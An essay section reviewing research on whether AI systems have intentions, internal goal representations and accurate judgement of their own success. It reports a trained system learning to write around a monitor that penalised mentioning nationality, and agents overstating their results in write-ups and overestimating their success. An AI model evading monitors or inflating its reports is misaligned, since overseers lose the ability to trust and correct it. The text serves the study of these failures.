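In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use the example of a dog to ask when deception is strategic. The dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, but plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. The second explanation would be more likely if the dog kept whining at an owner who was obviously sceptical.

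Researchers rewarded an AI system for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The system learned to write more critically about the other applicants, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or training may simply have given it a habit of describing those applicants more harshly. The summaries could be the same in either case.

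Role-play also makes intention harder to test for. If someone tells a language model to play a liar, the purpose of its false statements may be to deceive the listener or only to follow the instructions.

Varying the circumstances can rule out some explanations, but only those the observer thinks to test. *Intentional policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2026) uses records of behaviour to estimate how committed an agent is to various outcomes, such as delivering soup in a cooking game. People who know the game supply the list of possible desires. The method can show that one of these desires explains much of what the agent does, and it can reveal behaviour that none of them explains. It cannot show that the agent represents the desire, or rule out that a desire missing from the list explains the same behaviour equally well.

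Behaviour alone cannot distinguish two intentions, or an intention from a learned response, if both produce the same behaviour in every situation tested. It also cannot show whether a system that failed lacked the goal or only the ability to achieve it.

### Looking for the goal inside

Arghal and colleagues tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, and examined its internal activity as it moved one square at a time through grids to reach a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The model received the whole grid as text.

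The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not relying on a preference for certain directions.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from other games to associate keys with progress. The way was already open, so under Ward and colleagues' test the model no longer had a reason to fetch the key as a means to the goal.

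The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The best probe identified up to 76% of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Other probes predicted the model's next move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for guessing.

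The grid that the probe reconstructed made it possible to test whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong map, which behaviour alone could not show. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have been heading for the goal with a slightly wrong map. Some of these matches could be coincidences, however, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better, with about 87% correct there and 82.5% correct on the reconstructed grid. The researchers think this is because the probe had to choose a single square for the goal even though the model's own representation was blurred.

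The evidence that these representations *guide* the model is weaker. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Its moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either at the places in the text that described the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing a whole description in every layer comes close to showing the model a different grid. There was no effect when they changed a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had found the map.

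*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap. A probe could estimate how firmly a model had settled on one action from the model's activity near the end of its reasoning (a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on length). But when the researchers pushed this activity in a direction associated with a particular action, the model took that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they pushed it in a random direction.

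A probe can find information that the model does not use, just as a thermometer can show a room's temperature without affecting whether anyone opens the window. These failed interventions do not prove that the models lack guiding representations, which may be spread over many parts of the network, but they leave the case for an intention incomplete. The grid task also cannot provide evidence of a purpose, because reaching the square is the result, and there was no further consequence for the model to want.

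### Judging one's own success

None of these tests measures whether an agent can tell if it has succeeded. There is now a good deal of evidence about how well agents built on language models can do this, and most of it suggests they do it poorly.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted that they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than those made after the agents had seen their own work, although the difference was not always significant. The estimates were most accurate when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs. The agents could apparently find evidence of failure, but did not use it well when simply asked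 how they had done.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks with several requirements. As the models worked, they lowered their forecasts of how much they would complete. Their judgements were more accurate after the task than before it, but they still overestimated what they had completed, and they had become more confident.

Agents can also fail to gather the evidence they need. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted higher scores for themselves than they achieved, though giving them more information reduced the error. In one task, agents answering astronomy questions could consult a specialist model that was worse than the general model they ran on. They rarely declined to use it, possibly because they never tried answering the questions without it and so had nothing to compare its answers with.

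*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had not seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, but their write-ups overstated their results.

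These findings are relevant to monitoring, but they do not show that the agents fail to monitor what they do. An agent may correct dozens of errors while it works and still misjudge the finished product. William James's patient was also wrong about whether he had raised his arm, and people in Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiment corrected hand movements that they could not describe.

Writing up results is itself an action, and something other than the agent's check on its work may guide it. An agent that falsely reports a success may have misread its data, in which case its monitoring is at fault. Or it may have registered the failure and reported a success anyway, in which case its monitoring may be fine and the question is what it wants the report to achieve. One could distinguish these cases by observing what the agent does when success would allow it to stop and failure would require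 more work. An agent that claims to have finished but keeps running experiments has probably registered that something is still wrong.
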